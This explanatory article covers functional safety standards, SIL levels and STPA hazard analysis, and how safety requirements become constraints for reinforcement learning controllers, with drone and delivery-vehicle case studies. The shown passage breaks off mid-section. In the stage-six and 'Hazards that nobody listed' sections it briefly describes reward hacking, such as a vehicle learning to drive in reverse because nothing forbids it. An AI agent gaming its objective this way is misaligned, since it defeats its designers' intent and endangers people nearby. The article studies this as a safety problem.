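# Functional Safety Requirements as Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

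## Functional safety and reinforcement learning in brief

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection functions working correctly. Engineers work out how the machine could hurt people, decide which protective functions it needs, and set a required reliability for each one. Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Researchers have tried to combine the two by writing safety requirements as mathematical constraints that the agent must satisfy while maximizing its score. They hope that learned controllers could then run robots, vehicles and industrial plant in places where a mistake can injure someone.

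### A guard that stops a robot

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* cites Korean records of 369 robot-related accidents that injured operators from 2009 to 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a similar accident in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of its technical manual. A worker walked into the space around a material-handling robot during automatic operation, and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a post. OSHA gives two possible causes: the fencing let a person in without triggering a stop, and the post was placed where it could trap someone.

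A fenced robot usually has a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. The hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm, is a moving arm with a person in reach. The safety function is to stop the arm when the gate opens. The safe state is the condition in which that function leaves the machine, here an arm at rest with no power to its motors. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of a pressurised plant, where the safe state may instead be an open relief valve.

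Moving the post would also have helped the worker, but it would not count as functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the standard that most of the field is based on. The Commission's introductory guide (IEC 2004) illustrates the distinction with an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is an example of functional safety, but insulation that tolerates the heat is not, even though it protects against the same hazard. IEC gives primary importance to measures that remove or reduce a hazard through design, and functional safety deals with whatever hazard remains.

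A functional safety requirement comes from two analyses. A hazard analysis establishes what the safety function must do, and a risk assessment establishes how reliably it must do it, based on how severe the injury could be and how often people are exposed to the danger. IEC's guide applies both to a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The risk depends on whether a failure could bruise the operator or sever a hand, and on whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The resulting requirement is that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The function must also meet safety integrity level 2, the second of four grades of reliability.

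IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot installations, sets a default of safety integrity level 2, or performance level d on a parallel scale, for protective stops. The same default applies to the function that limits a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second. A designer who wants a different level must do a fuller risk assessment and document it.

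None of this eliminates risk. Safety in this sense means risk below a level that society tolerates. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that this level differs between settings, so a military aircraft and a commercial one of the same design may face different limits.

The requirement covers the whole chain from sensor to brake. It doesn't cover the machine's ordinary control system if separate equipment provides the protection. If the control system performs a safety function itself, it becomes a safety-related system, and the strictest level that applies to any of its functions applies to the whole system unless those functions are sufficiently independent of each other. This distinction matters a great deal for a learned controller, because if it performs a safety function, its builders have to show that people can depend on it for their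 lives, rather than just that it does its job.

### The four safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits a safety function's dangerous failures, which are measured differently depending on how often the function has to act. For a pressure trip that acts once in several years, engineers calculate the average probability that it will fail when needed. For a function that acts often or continuously, they calculate dangerous failures per hour. The dividing line is usually one demand a year, so the hourly measure applies to a gate that workers open every shift. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the SIL bands for both measures, and *SIL Calculations* (The 61508 Association, 2024) also expresses the on-demand bands as factors by which the function reduces risk.

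| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

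SIL 2 means fewer than one failure in 100 demands, or fewer than one in about 100 years of continuous operation. Lundteigen and Rausand get the second figure in *Concepts and Requirements* by rounding a year up to 10,000 hours.

For a safety function that acts on demand, the rate of dangerous events that get past it equals the demand rate multiplied by its probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and colleagues apply this to a flare system, which burns off gas when a plant has to release pressure. With two demands a year, their example function may fail on at most 0.5% of them, which puts it in SIL 2. With twenty demands a year, at the same plant and with the same tolerable accident rate, the limit drops to 0.05%, and the function needs SIL 3. A controller that pushes equipment to its limits more often can therefore raise the SIL required of the safety function behind it, and an agent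 that learns by exploring may well do this.

Engineers can estimate the probability of failure from component data. For a single chain of sensor, logic and valve, this probability is roughly λτ/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ is the time between tests. The division by two reflects that an undetected failure lasts half a test interval on average. In the flare example, λ is 4.1 failures per million hours, so keeping the probability at 0.005 requires a test about every 2,440 hours, or 3.6 times a year.

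### What a failure rate leaves out

The 61508 Association works through a larger system with three pressure transmitters, duplicated computing modules and two shut-off valves. The calculated probability of failure is 0.00129, a risk reduction factor of 777. The factor falls to 295 when the calculation assumes that tests miss some faults and that a larger share of failures hit duplicate parts together. Both results lie within SIL 2. The electronics that make the decision contribute only 0.0000019 of the original 0.00129, less than 0.2%. Valves and transmitters account for nearly all the rest.

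The decision-making part still matters, because the calculation covers only random hardware failures. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes and annotates the definitions in IEC 61508, which sharply distinguish these from systematic failures. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation. Nobody can say when a given part will break, but the failure rate across many parts is predictable. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification, design or code. It will recur in the same circumstances, even if an identical part replaces the broken one, until someone changes the design or the procedure behind it.

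Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic, including those of a trained neural network. If a network commands the wrong movement for some unusual arrangement of objects, the cause lies in the network and the same inputs will reproduce the error, even if it looks random to an observer. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to systematic failures, but concedes that this choice is controversial. Engineers instead use a non-numerical grade, "systematic capability", which expresses how suitable a component is for a function at a given SIL.

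There is some evidence that systematic mistakes deserve the attention they get. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation in 6%. By this count, nearly two-thirds of the failures were in place before the equipment went into service. Changes after commissioning accounted for another 20%, and operation and maintenance for the remaining 15%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE maintained in *Out of control* (2003) that the findings still held.

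This is why a SIL requires a development process as well as a numerical target. Lundteigen and Rausand divide a SIL requirement into hardware, software and systematic integrity, and a function must meet all three at the specified level. For software, developers choose from checklists of techniques, such as formal methods for writing the specification, programming languages with limited features, modular design, and several kinds of testing and verification. Higher levels call for more rigour. Records of past operation can support part of the case, but a controller developed without such a process does not qualify for a SIL, however low its measured failure rate.

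### The related standards

IEC 61508 is generic, and several industries have adapted it. The current second edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third. ISO 26262 adapts the standard for road vehicles and uses its own automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D. IEC 61511 governs protective systems in process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

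ISO 21448, also written for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A car's sensors and software may work as designed but be unable to handle a particular situation, or a driver may misuse them in a foreseeable way. Learned systems are especially prone to these hazards because the situations they can handle depend on those they encountered in training.

### How reinforcement learning works

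Suppose a learned program, called the agent, now moves the robot arm. At each step, perhaps twenty times a second, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation that includes joint angles, speeds and the position of the next part. It then picks an action, here a command to the motors. The arm moves, and the agent receives a new state and a reward, a number its designers have defined, such as +1 for each part in the right bin minus a small amount for energy used. The rule that picks an action from the state is called the policy. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

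The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π.

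The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include everything that matters. If it has no entry for a person standing behind the arm, training cannot teach the agent to respond to that person.

The discount factor γ sets how much weight future rewards get. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead has less than 1%. At twenty steps a second, 500 steps is 25 seconds, so harm that occurs half a minute after an action hardly affects the discounted total.

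In most applications the agent isn't given the probabilities P and has to learn from experience what its actions do. The policy starts out close to random. The training algorithm runs the policy, compares the resulting rewards with its predictions, adjusts the weights to make the better actions more likely, and repeats this, often for millions of steps. Proximal policy optimization, which the National Academies list among the popular algorithms, works this way. A robot arm that moved at random for its first hundred thousand steps would wreck itself and anything near it, so developers commonly train policies for physical machines in simulation and then transfer them to the hardware. Crashes in a simulator waste only computing time, but the policy adapts to the simulator's physics, including its errors.

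The objective J(π) does not distinguish an injury from any other loss of reward. The constrained Markov decision process extends the standard model with a separate cost signal and a limit on it. Most attempts to build in safety requirements start with this extension.

### Specified behaviour and optimised behaviour

A functional safety engineer begins by stating what the equipment shall do, and under IEC's guide the requirements are complete before design starts. In *What was Said, What was not Said*, Jahanian (2025), who works on protective systems for process plants, finds this impractical on real projects and recommends writing the specification in stages. Each requirement must still be written before the part of the design that depends on it. Jahanian also advises giving each requirement its own identification tag so that reviewers can follow it through design and testing. If a requirement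 is omitted, the designers will not provide for it, and the testers, who work from the same document, will not look for it. Process-industry specifications tend to list what must happen and omit what must never happen.

A learned policy is developed in the opposite order. Its developers choose a reward, a simulator and a network architecture, and an optimisation procedure finds weights that score well. Nobody decides what the arm should do when the gate is half open and a part is slipping from the gripper. The network still produces an action, as it does for every input, but that action isn't based on a requirement, and no reviewer can tag the weights responsible for it.

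*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) describes the result as a gap between AI methods and the techniques that conventional safety standards recommend, which developers will have to close with alternative safety arguments. According to the report, traditional arguments rely on proving that a system operates deterministically and that its operation is safe across all its functions. Determinism is probably the lesser difficulty, since a policy with frozen weights can return the same action for the same input every time. The policy still lacks a description of intended behaviour for an assessor to check it against. The reward comes closest, but it is totalled over time, while the requirement for the blade specifies what must happen within one second of a single event.

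## How a hazard becomes a requirement on a learning agent

Before a learning agent can respect a safety requirement, engineers have to express it in quantities that a training program can measure, such as a distance, a number of steps or a probability. They derive these quantities by working backwards from the harm. Researchers have published two cases of this method applied to a reinforcement learning controller, one for a simulated delivery drone and one for a simulated delivery vehicle. In both, the trained controller broke at least one of the original requirements.

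### From a loss to a requirement

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. Older methods mostly look for components that might break, but STPA also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold, triggering a false touchdown signal. The computer then shuts off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air.

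The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the method with an aircraft's automatic brakes. Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to people, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as too little deceleration after landing. They then invert a hazard to get a constraint on the system. In this example, the aircraft must slow down at no less than a set rate within a set time of landing.

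The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system command which others. The flight crew command a brake control unit, the unit commands the wheel brakes, and information such as wheel speed travels back up the chain.

The third step is to identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types. A command may be missing when the system needs it, or given when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or out of order, and a continuous command may stop too soon or last too long. For example, automatic braking is unsafe during a normal takeoff, and not having it is unsafe during a landing.

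Fourth, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. For example, wheel speed can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the brake unit may register that the aircraft has already stopped and fail to brake. Fifth, they derive requirements to prevent the unsafe actions. The Handbook includes this derivation within its four steps, but the researchers who adapted STPA to learned systems list it separately.

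The 2020 edition of Thomas's *STPA Introduction* has a sentence template for each type of unsafe action. In these templates, a controller shall give command Y in condition D, shall not give it in condition E, shall give it within F seconds of event G, or shall stop giving it within H seconds of event J. The one-second limit for the rotating blade fits the third template.

STPA is a worst-case method. Analysts record an unsafe action even if a backup would probably catch it. They don't debate how likely the worst case is, so the required reliability has to come from a separate risk assessment. STPA also takes a lot of expert labour, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), and engineers mainly use it in fields such as aviation.

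### Where the control diagram runs out

An analyst using STPA can draw a neural network as a single box. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies the ordinary method to a network that works alongside a run-time safety mechanism. Adding detail inside the box is harder. In the aircraft example, by contrast, the analyst can split the brake unit into an automatic braking controller and a hydraulic controller. The analyst then assigns each responsibility, such as pulsing the brakes in a skid, to a particular part and can check that this part receives the feedback it needs.

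A policy trained end to end maps sensor readings directly to motor commands, and no identifiable part of it is responsible for avoiding trees. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the second step of the analysis unworkable. Checking every combination of state and action instead quickly becomes computationally intractable when both are continuous.

RL-STPA divides the mission into phases and leaves the controller whole. The phases of a flight follow one another in time, and testers can run a trained policy on one phase without knowing which weights are responsible for it. In the second step, a list of phases therefore replaces the control diagram. Much of the fourth step is done by experiment. Testers disturb the sensors, the motors and the surroundings, and look for conditions that occur together with failure. This finds correlations, but the paper acknowledges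 that it gives limited insight into why the network acted as it did.

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended the diagram instead. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and their table shows that only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds the developers as controllers whose actions can be unsafe. For an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, one such action is "incomplete reward function design", because leaving a secondary goal out of the reward can cause a collision long after training ends.

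This addition is useful because it includes the reward in the hazard analysis. The resulting requirements are weaker. For one fault in the network's estimates, they are to augment the training data, balance exploration against exploitation, replay past experience and add intermediate rewards. Any competent developer might do these things anyway, and none of the requirements specifies when the brakes must act. Qi and colleagues judge that DeepSTPA is more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but takes longer, though this is their own assessment of their own example.

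### A drone in a forest

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried RL-STPA on a simulated quadrotor that delivers a package in a forest. Its operating requirements are a maximum speed of 15 m/s, a minimum separation of 0.25 m from obstacles, and delivery within 0.5 m of the target.

The analysis starts with four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure. It then identifies three hazards, which are that the drone may come too close to an obstacle, fail to reach its destination, or fail to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Inverting the first hazard gives constraint SC-1, which requires the drone to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. Constraint SC-2 requires the system to detect a breach of SC-1 and act on it before a collision. The 0.25 m figure came from the operating requirements, not the analysis, and neither constraint specifies a tolerable failure rate.

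The mission has three phases: takeoff and cruise, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. One policy was trained on the whole mission for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimization, and obstacle avoidance was then tested by itself. In that test, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach the same distance on the far side.

RL-STPA calls for disturbances including sensor noise, blocked views, delayed readings, sluggish motors, fog and wind of up to 40 mph. The published case reports results only for wind and tree arrangement. With one tree and no wind, all 20 flights succeeded. A cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90%. With a single tree, the success rate was 100% in 2.25 m/s wind, but fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s.

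However, a flight could count as successful without satisfying SC-1. Even in still air with a single tree, the drone passed within 0.25 m of the tree without hitting anything. The paper still concludes that the policy is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 m/s, provided that obstacles don't vary in size. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's own analysis, which lists a breach of minimum separation as its first hazard. STPA treats a hazard as something to prevent even when it doesn't lead to a crash. The sample is also small. Twenty successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

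Wind and clustered trees caused failures mostly because the drone swerved too little, and in wind sometimes too much. The analysis lists this as an unsafe control action in which the agent does not apply "obstacle avoidance" strongly enough. But the network has no obstacle avoidance command. It outputs low-level control signals at every step, and "obstacle avoidance" is the analyst's name for a series of these signals.

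The last step feeds the findings back into training. The authors added stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles. During testing they had already scored the drone with a penalty of this kind,

penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

where d is the measured distance to the obstacle in metres. At 0.25 m the penalty is zero, and at contact it is −5. In this form the requirement becomes a price, and an agent may still find it worth paying for a shorter route.

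*RL-STPA* omits the retraining results for lack of space. They appear in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from the previous September, which reports that the success rate rose from 55% to 95% after training with wind. The slides give 55% as the result for "heavy wind", but the paper gives 55% for medium wind and 40% for heavy. The paper also contradicts the slides' claim that the drone maintained minimum separation in still air. The improvement in success is large enough that wind training probably helped, but neither source gives separation distances for the retrained drone, so it's unknown whether the new policy satisfies SC-1.

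### Assurance cases for learned components

Engineers must also show outsiders that the safety requirements are the right ones and that the controller meets them. They usually do this with an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Most draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes the notation's elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications record what the argument depends on. In the paper's example, the strategy is to argue separately about each identified hazard, and one resulting claim is that hazard H1 no longer exists.

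Hazard analysis can directly supply the claims in a safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) does this for SimLingo, a learned driving model that also takes instructions in language, and uses the resulting claims to find safety requirements that are still outstanding. However, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that developers sometimes draw the safety case diagram after making their decisions, to document them.

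Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, aim to prevent this by tying the argument to the development process. AMLAS combines argument templates with six stages of work, and the process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system. Its use for reinforcement learning is limited because, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, AMLAS deals with offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples.

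### Why the requirements concern sequences

An object detector gives one answer per image, and a tester can mark each answer right or wrong, so a requirement can limit the share of pedestrians that the detector misses. A tester can seldom mark a policy's individual actions this way. For example, steering towards a tree is harmless if the next few actions turn the drone away. At 15 m/s the drone covers 0.25 m in a sixtieth of a second, so a sensor registers a breach of SC-1 only after the policy has made the decision that caused it.

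*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) says that AMLAS needs a separate version for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL, mainly because the people writing the requirements usually don't know how states and actions are related. Discovering that relationship is the agent's task. The requirement writers can seldom say which action is safe in which state, but they can say what must not happen during a mission. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical example, that the agent must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps.

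For an object detector, engineers have to translate "the car must not hit pedestrians" into tolerable rates of missed detections and false alarms. But when a learned policy has full control of a machine, the requirement on the policy is nearly the same as the requirement on the machine. This removes a translation step that could lose meaning, but developers then have to train and test the policy against requirements that cover whole missions.

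### A delivery vehicle in six stages

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated two-wheel-drive vehicle that must carry goods to a goal. The environment contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, where something unspecified could damage the goods. The vehicle starts each mission with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

The first stage sets the scope and collects the safety requirements. A hazard and operability study, in which a team looks systematically for dangerous deviations from the intended operation, found that a total of around 20 steps in unsafe zones puts the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter because somebody has to retrieve a damaged vehicle, which exposes that person to danger. The three requirements are:

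- **SR1:** the vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** the vehicle spends no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone.
- **SR3:** the probability of hitting the obstacle on a mission is no more than 0.1.

The 20-step limit is based on a hazard study. The 0.6 comes from unspecified "domain knowledge", and Imrie and colleagues do not derive the 0.1. Allowing a collision on one mission in ten would be startlingly lax for a machine that works near people, so these numbers are best read as placeholders in a demonstration.

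Stage two normally translates system requirements into requirements on the learned component. Here the policy has complete control of the vehicle, so SR1 to SR3 carry over unchanged. SR2 and SR3 are flagged for the developers because they may conflict with reaching the goal quickly.

The third stage of AMLAS-RL calls for three plans instead of the dataset that supervised learning would need, because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data as it acts. The plans cover training, the developers' own tests, and verification by an independent team. The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the system, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it. The usual criteria for good data now apply mostly to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the whole operating domain (the conditions in which the machine is supposed to work).

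The developers write the reward in stage four. At each step the vehicle earns an amount proportional to the distance it has gained towards the goal. It loses 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. (The printed formula subtracts costs that are already negative, which would turn both penalties into bonuses. The text makes it clear that the authors meant penalties.)

Most of SR2 has been lost at this point. The reward omits the 20-step limit and subtracts the same 0.1 for the twenty-first step in a zone as for the first. Even if the reward included the limit, the network could not have learned to respect it exactly, because the policy has no memory of earlier steps and its input doesn't count the steps already spent in zones. The input consists only of 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle. A vehicle that has used 19 of its 20 steps therefore receives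 the same input as one that has used none, and chooses the same action. The remaining energy, on which SR1 depends, is also missing from both the input and the reward.

In stage five the verification team ran 500 missions with random layouts and 250 targeted missions that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also used model checking, which calculates the probability of an outcome from a mathematical model. Their model describes each moment of a mission only by the vehicle's status, its energy and its distances from the obstacle and the zones. They estimated the probabilities of moving between these states from 5,000 further trials. The calculation is exact for the model, but how closely the model matches the missions depends on those estimates and on the simplified description.

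| Test | Reached goal in time (SR1: at least 60%) | Average steps in unsafe zones (SR2: at most 20) | Collisions (SR3: at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Targeted verification, 250 missions | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The targeted tests are the most informative. When the vehicle started near the obstacle, it failed to meet SR1 and SR2, which results from the random layouts had given little reason to expect. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to stage three and revising the plans.

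The passes are less convincing than they look. A result of 60.8% over 500 missions has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60%. Likewise, the failing result of 57.6% over 250 missions doesn't firmly establish that the true rate is below 60%. In the developers' tests, 60.2% of missions reached the goal and 7.56% ended in a collision, so the remaining third or so ran out of energy. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 units of energy left, which suggests that the vehicle probably got stuck somewhere on the missions that ran out. A requirement based only on the overall success rate won't reveal this problem.

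A more basic problem is that SR2 sets a limit of 20 steps for each mission, but the team checked it with an average over missions, which can stay under 20 while many missions exceed it. With an average of 15.51, nearly three-quarters of the missions could in principle have gone over the limit. Training methods that constrain an expected cost have the same weakness because, as *RECREG* (2026) puts it, they enforce safety only in expectation. The targeted tests do show that the vehicle breached SR2, since their average of 23.48 is only possible if some missions exceeded 20 steps.

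The formal version of the requirements also contains a mistake. The definitions assign status 2 to a collision and status 3 to reaching the goal, but the formulas for the model checker require status 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and status 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. Taken literally, the vehicle must crash on most missions and rarely reach the goal. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably in the printed text and not in the calculation. It still shows why specifications need independent review, because a model checker would accept either version.

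The sixth stage tests the policy inside the complete system. The vehicle failed stage five and never reached this one, but the paper describes what developers would look for. One concern is reward hacking, where a policy scores well by behaving in a way its designers did not want. For example, a vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. Developers would also log the sequence of states before each fault, and might add a shield, a component that replaces a dangerous action with one known to be safe.

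### Questions and fail-safe states

An assurance case starts from the claim that the system is safe and collects support for it, which invites confirmation bias. To counter this, the SAFE-RL framework, described in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), replaces the claims with questions. It keeps the tree structure of Goal Structuring Notation, with three overall goals that branch into subgoals. Each subgoal has questions about the design, which developers must answer with evidence, either from a set of options or in their own justification. Ten of the questions concern safety, seven robustness, six generalisation to new conditions and four transparency.

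Questions like these might have exposed the mismatch between SR2 and its test, because a developer who has to produce evidence for a per-mission limit may notice that an average doesn't show whether each mission stayed within it. SAFE-RL is a way of examining a design and its requirements. It does not produce the limit, and would work best after a hazard analysis such as STPA.

An earlier paper, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018), considers a harder case than the drone or the vehicle, an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Evidence from testing before release becomes weaker as the agent changes, because it may no longer make the same decisions, so the paper's safety argument covers the changes as well. Its top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others: the present configuration is safe, each reconfiguration in response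 to reward or cost is safe, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state when no safe reconfiguration exists, and that state is itself safe.

Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for all four claims to later work. The third and fourth would be hard to support for many machines. A factory arm can stop where it is, but a drone flying through a forest at 15 m/s can't safely cut its motors. The transition also depends on warning signs that appear early enough, and choosing them requires some understanding of how the learned policy behaves.

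Bragg and Habli also raise an objection to constraining an agent at all. Designers base constraints on their own idea of what is safe, and if that idea is too pessimistic, the constraints may keep the agent from discovering a safer course of action. Too many constraints could then make a system less safe. This is possible in principle, but they give no measured example. They suggest letting the agent make its mistakes in simulation, as both later projects did.

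### Hazards that nobody listed

Every method described so far works from a list of hazards, and a hazard missing from the list gets no constraint, no penalty in the reward and no test. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that a shield designed for the known hazards won't reliably catch an unlisted hazard either. HSE found that inadequate specification was the most frequent primary cause of control system incidents, which suggests that such omissions are common even without machine learning.

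Learning makes a missing requirement more dangerous in one respect. A human programmer with no instruction about reversing will probably still make the vehicle drive forwards, out of habit and common sense. An optimiser lacks both and will settle on any behaviour that scores well. That could include always driving in reverse, as the hypothetical vehicle does, because this breaks none of SR1 to SR3.

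The STPA Handbook requires every unsafe control action to trace back to a listed hazard, so an analyst who finds a dangerous command that matches no listed hazard may have found a missing one. This check depends on someone thinking of the command. Perturbation tests like those in RL-STPA can reveal behaviour that nobody thought of, but only under the conditions the testers chose to vary, and only if the simulator includes whatever could be harmed.

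There is also little guidance on judging the requirements themselves. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the literature and examines AMLAS and its companion process SACE, which derives requirements for a whole autonomous system. It finds that neither process explains in detail how to write a clear safety requirement for a learned component, assess it, or show that it traces back to the system's requirements. The criticism carries some weight because Hawkins is also the lead author of AMLAS.

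The drone's list has a gap of this sort. The first loss listed is death or injury, but the three hazards concern separation from obstacles, arrival at the target and recovery from manoeuvres. None of them covers a package that comes loose above a footpath. An engineer could satisfy both constraints, retrain the policy until the drone never comes within 0.25 m of a tree, and support the claim for each listed hazard with evidence. The drone could still drop its package on someone below.

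## How a requirement is written as a constraint

Developers can turn one safety requirement into several mathematical constraints, and a policy that satisfies one of them may violate another. An example of such a requirement is that a robot arm must never move faster than 250 mm/s while a person is near it.

We need an exact distance to check the rule, so we define "near" as within two metres. The cost cₜ at step t is 1 if the arm exceeds 250 mm/s while someone is within that distance, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the costs over a run, meaning one complete mission or shift, is the number of steps on which the arm broke the rule.

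### The constrained Markov decision process

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the expected total of these costs:

maximise E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

subject to E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and d is the cost limit. For the arm, the constraint limits the average discounted number of violating steps.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven constraint forms and count this one among the most popular. Total cost has the same structure as total reward, so methods for estimating and improving one also work for the other. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit, as Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers can therefore keep the speed rule separate from other requirements, such as a limit on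 contact force.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) gives the example of a cart that has to balance a pole and pass it under a hanging obstacle. Three of the five requirements concern safety: the pole must never fall, the pole must never hit the obstacle, and the cart must never leave its track. Each of these becomes a cost of 0 or 1, and the user sets a separate limit for each cost. The other two requirements, reaching the target and comfort, go into the reward. The cart earns the reward by reaching the target, and comfort only adjusts it.

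Berducci and Grosu interpret each cost total as a probability of failure, discounted over time. This works because their episodes end at the first violation, so each episode can contain only one. But discounting greatly reduces the weight of late violations. With γ at 0.99, a policy that failed at step 500 of every episode would have a cost total of only 0.0066 and satisfy a limit of 0.01.

### What an average hides

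Even without the discount, the constraint still applies only to an average over runs. Suppose a delivery vehicle spends 6 steps in a danger zone on 90% of its missions and 100 steps on the other 10%. The mean is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 100 = 15.4, which is under a limit of 20, but one mission in ten exceeds that limit by a factor of five. The average that Imrie and colleagues reported could conceal a pattern like this. *SteinGate* (2026) also criticizes expected-cost limits because many safe runs can offset rare catastrophic failures.

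Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the size of this effect on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks. The tasks allow a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten with the highest cost. Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, these averages ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

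Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on mean cost, so they are not examples of an acceptable mean obscuring high-cost episodes. Only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task met the limit. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also performed poorly, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms on the same task. The study is better evidence that standard algorithms exceed their limits than that they meet them on average while still producing high-cost episodes.

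### Limits on the chance of a violation

A chance constraint limits how many runs may contain a violation at all:

P( cₜ = 1 for some step t in the run ) ≤ δ

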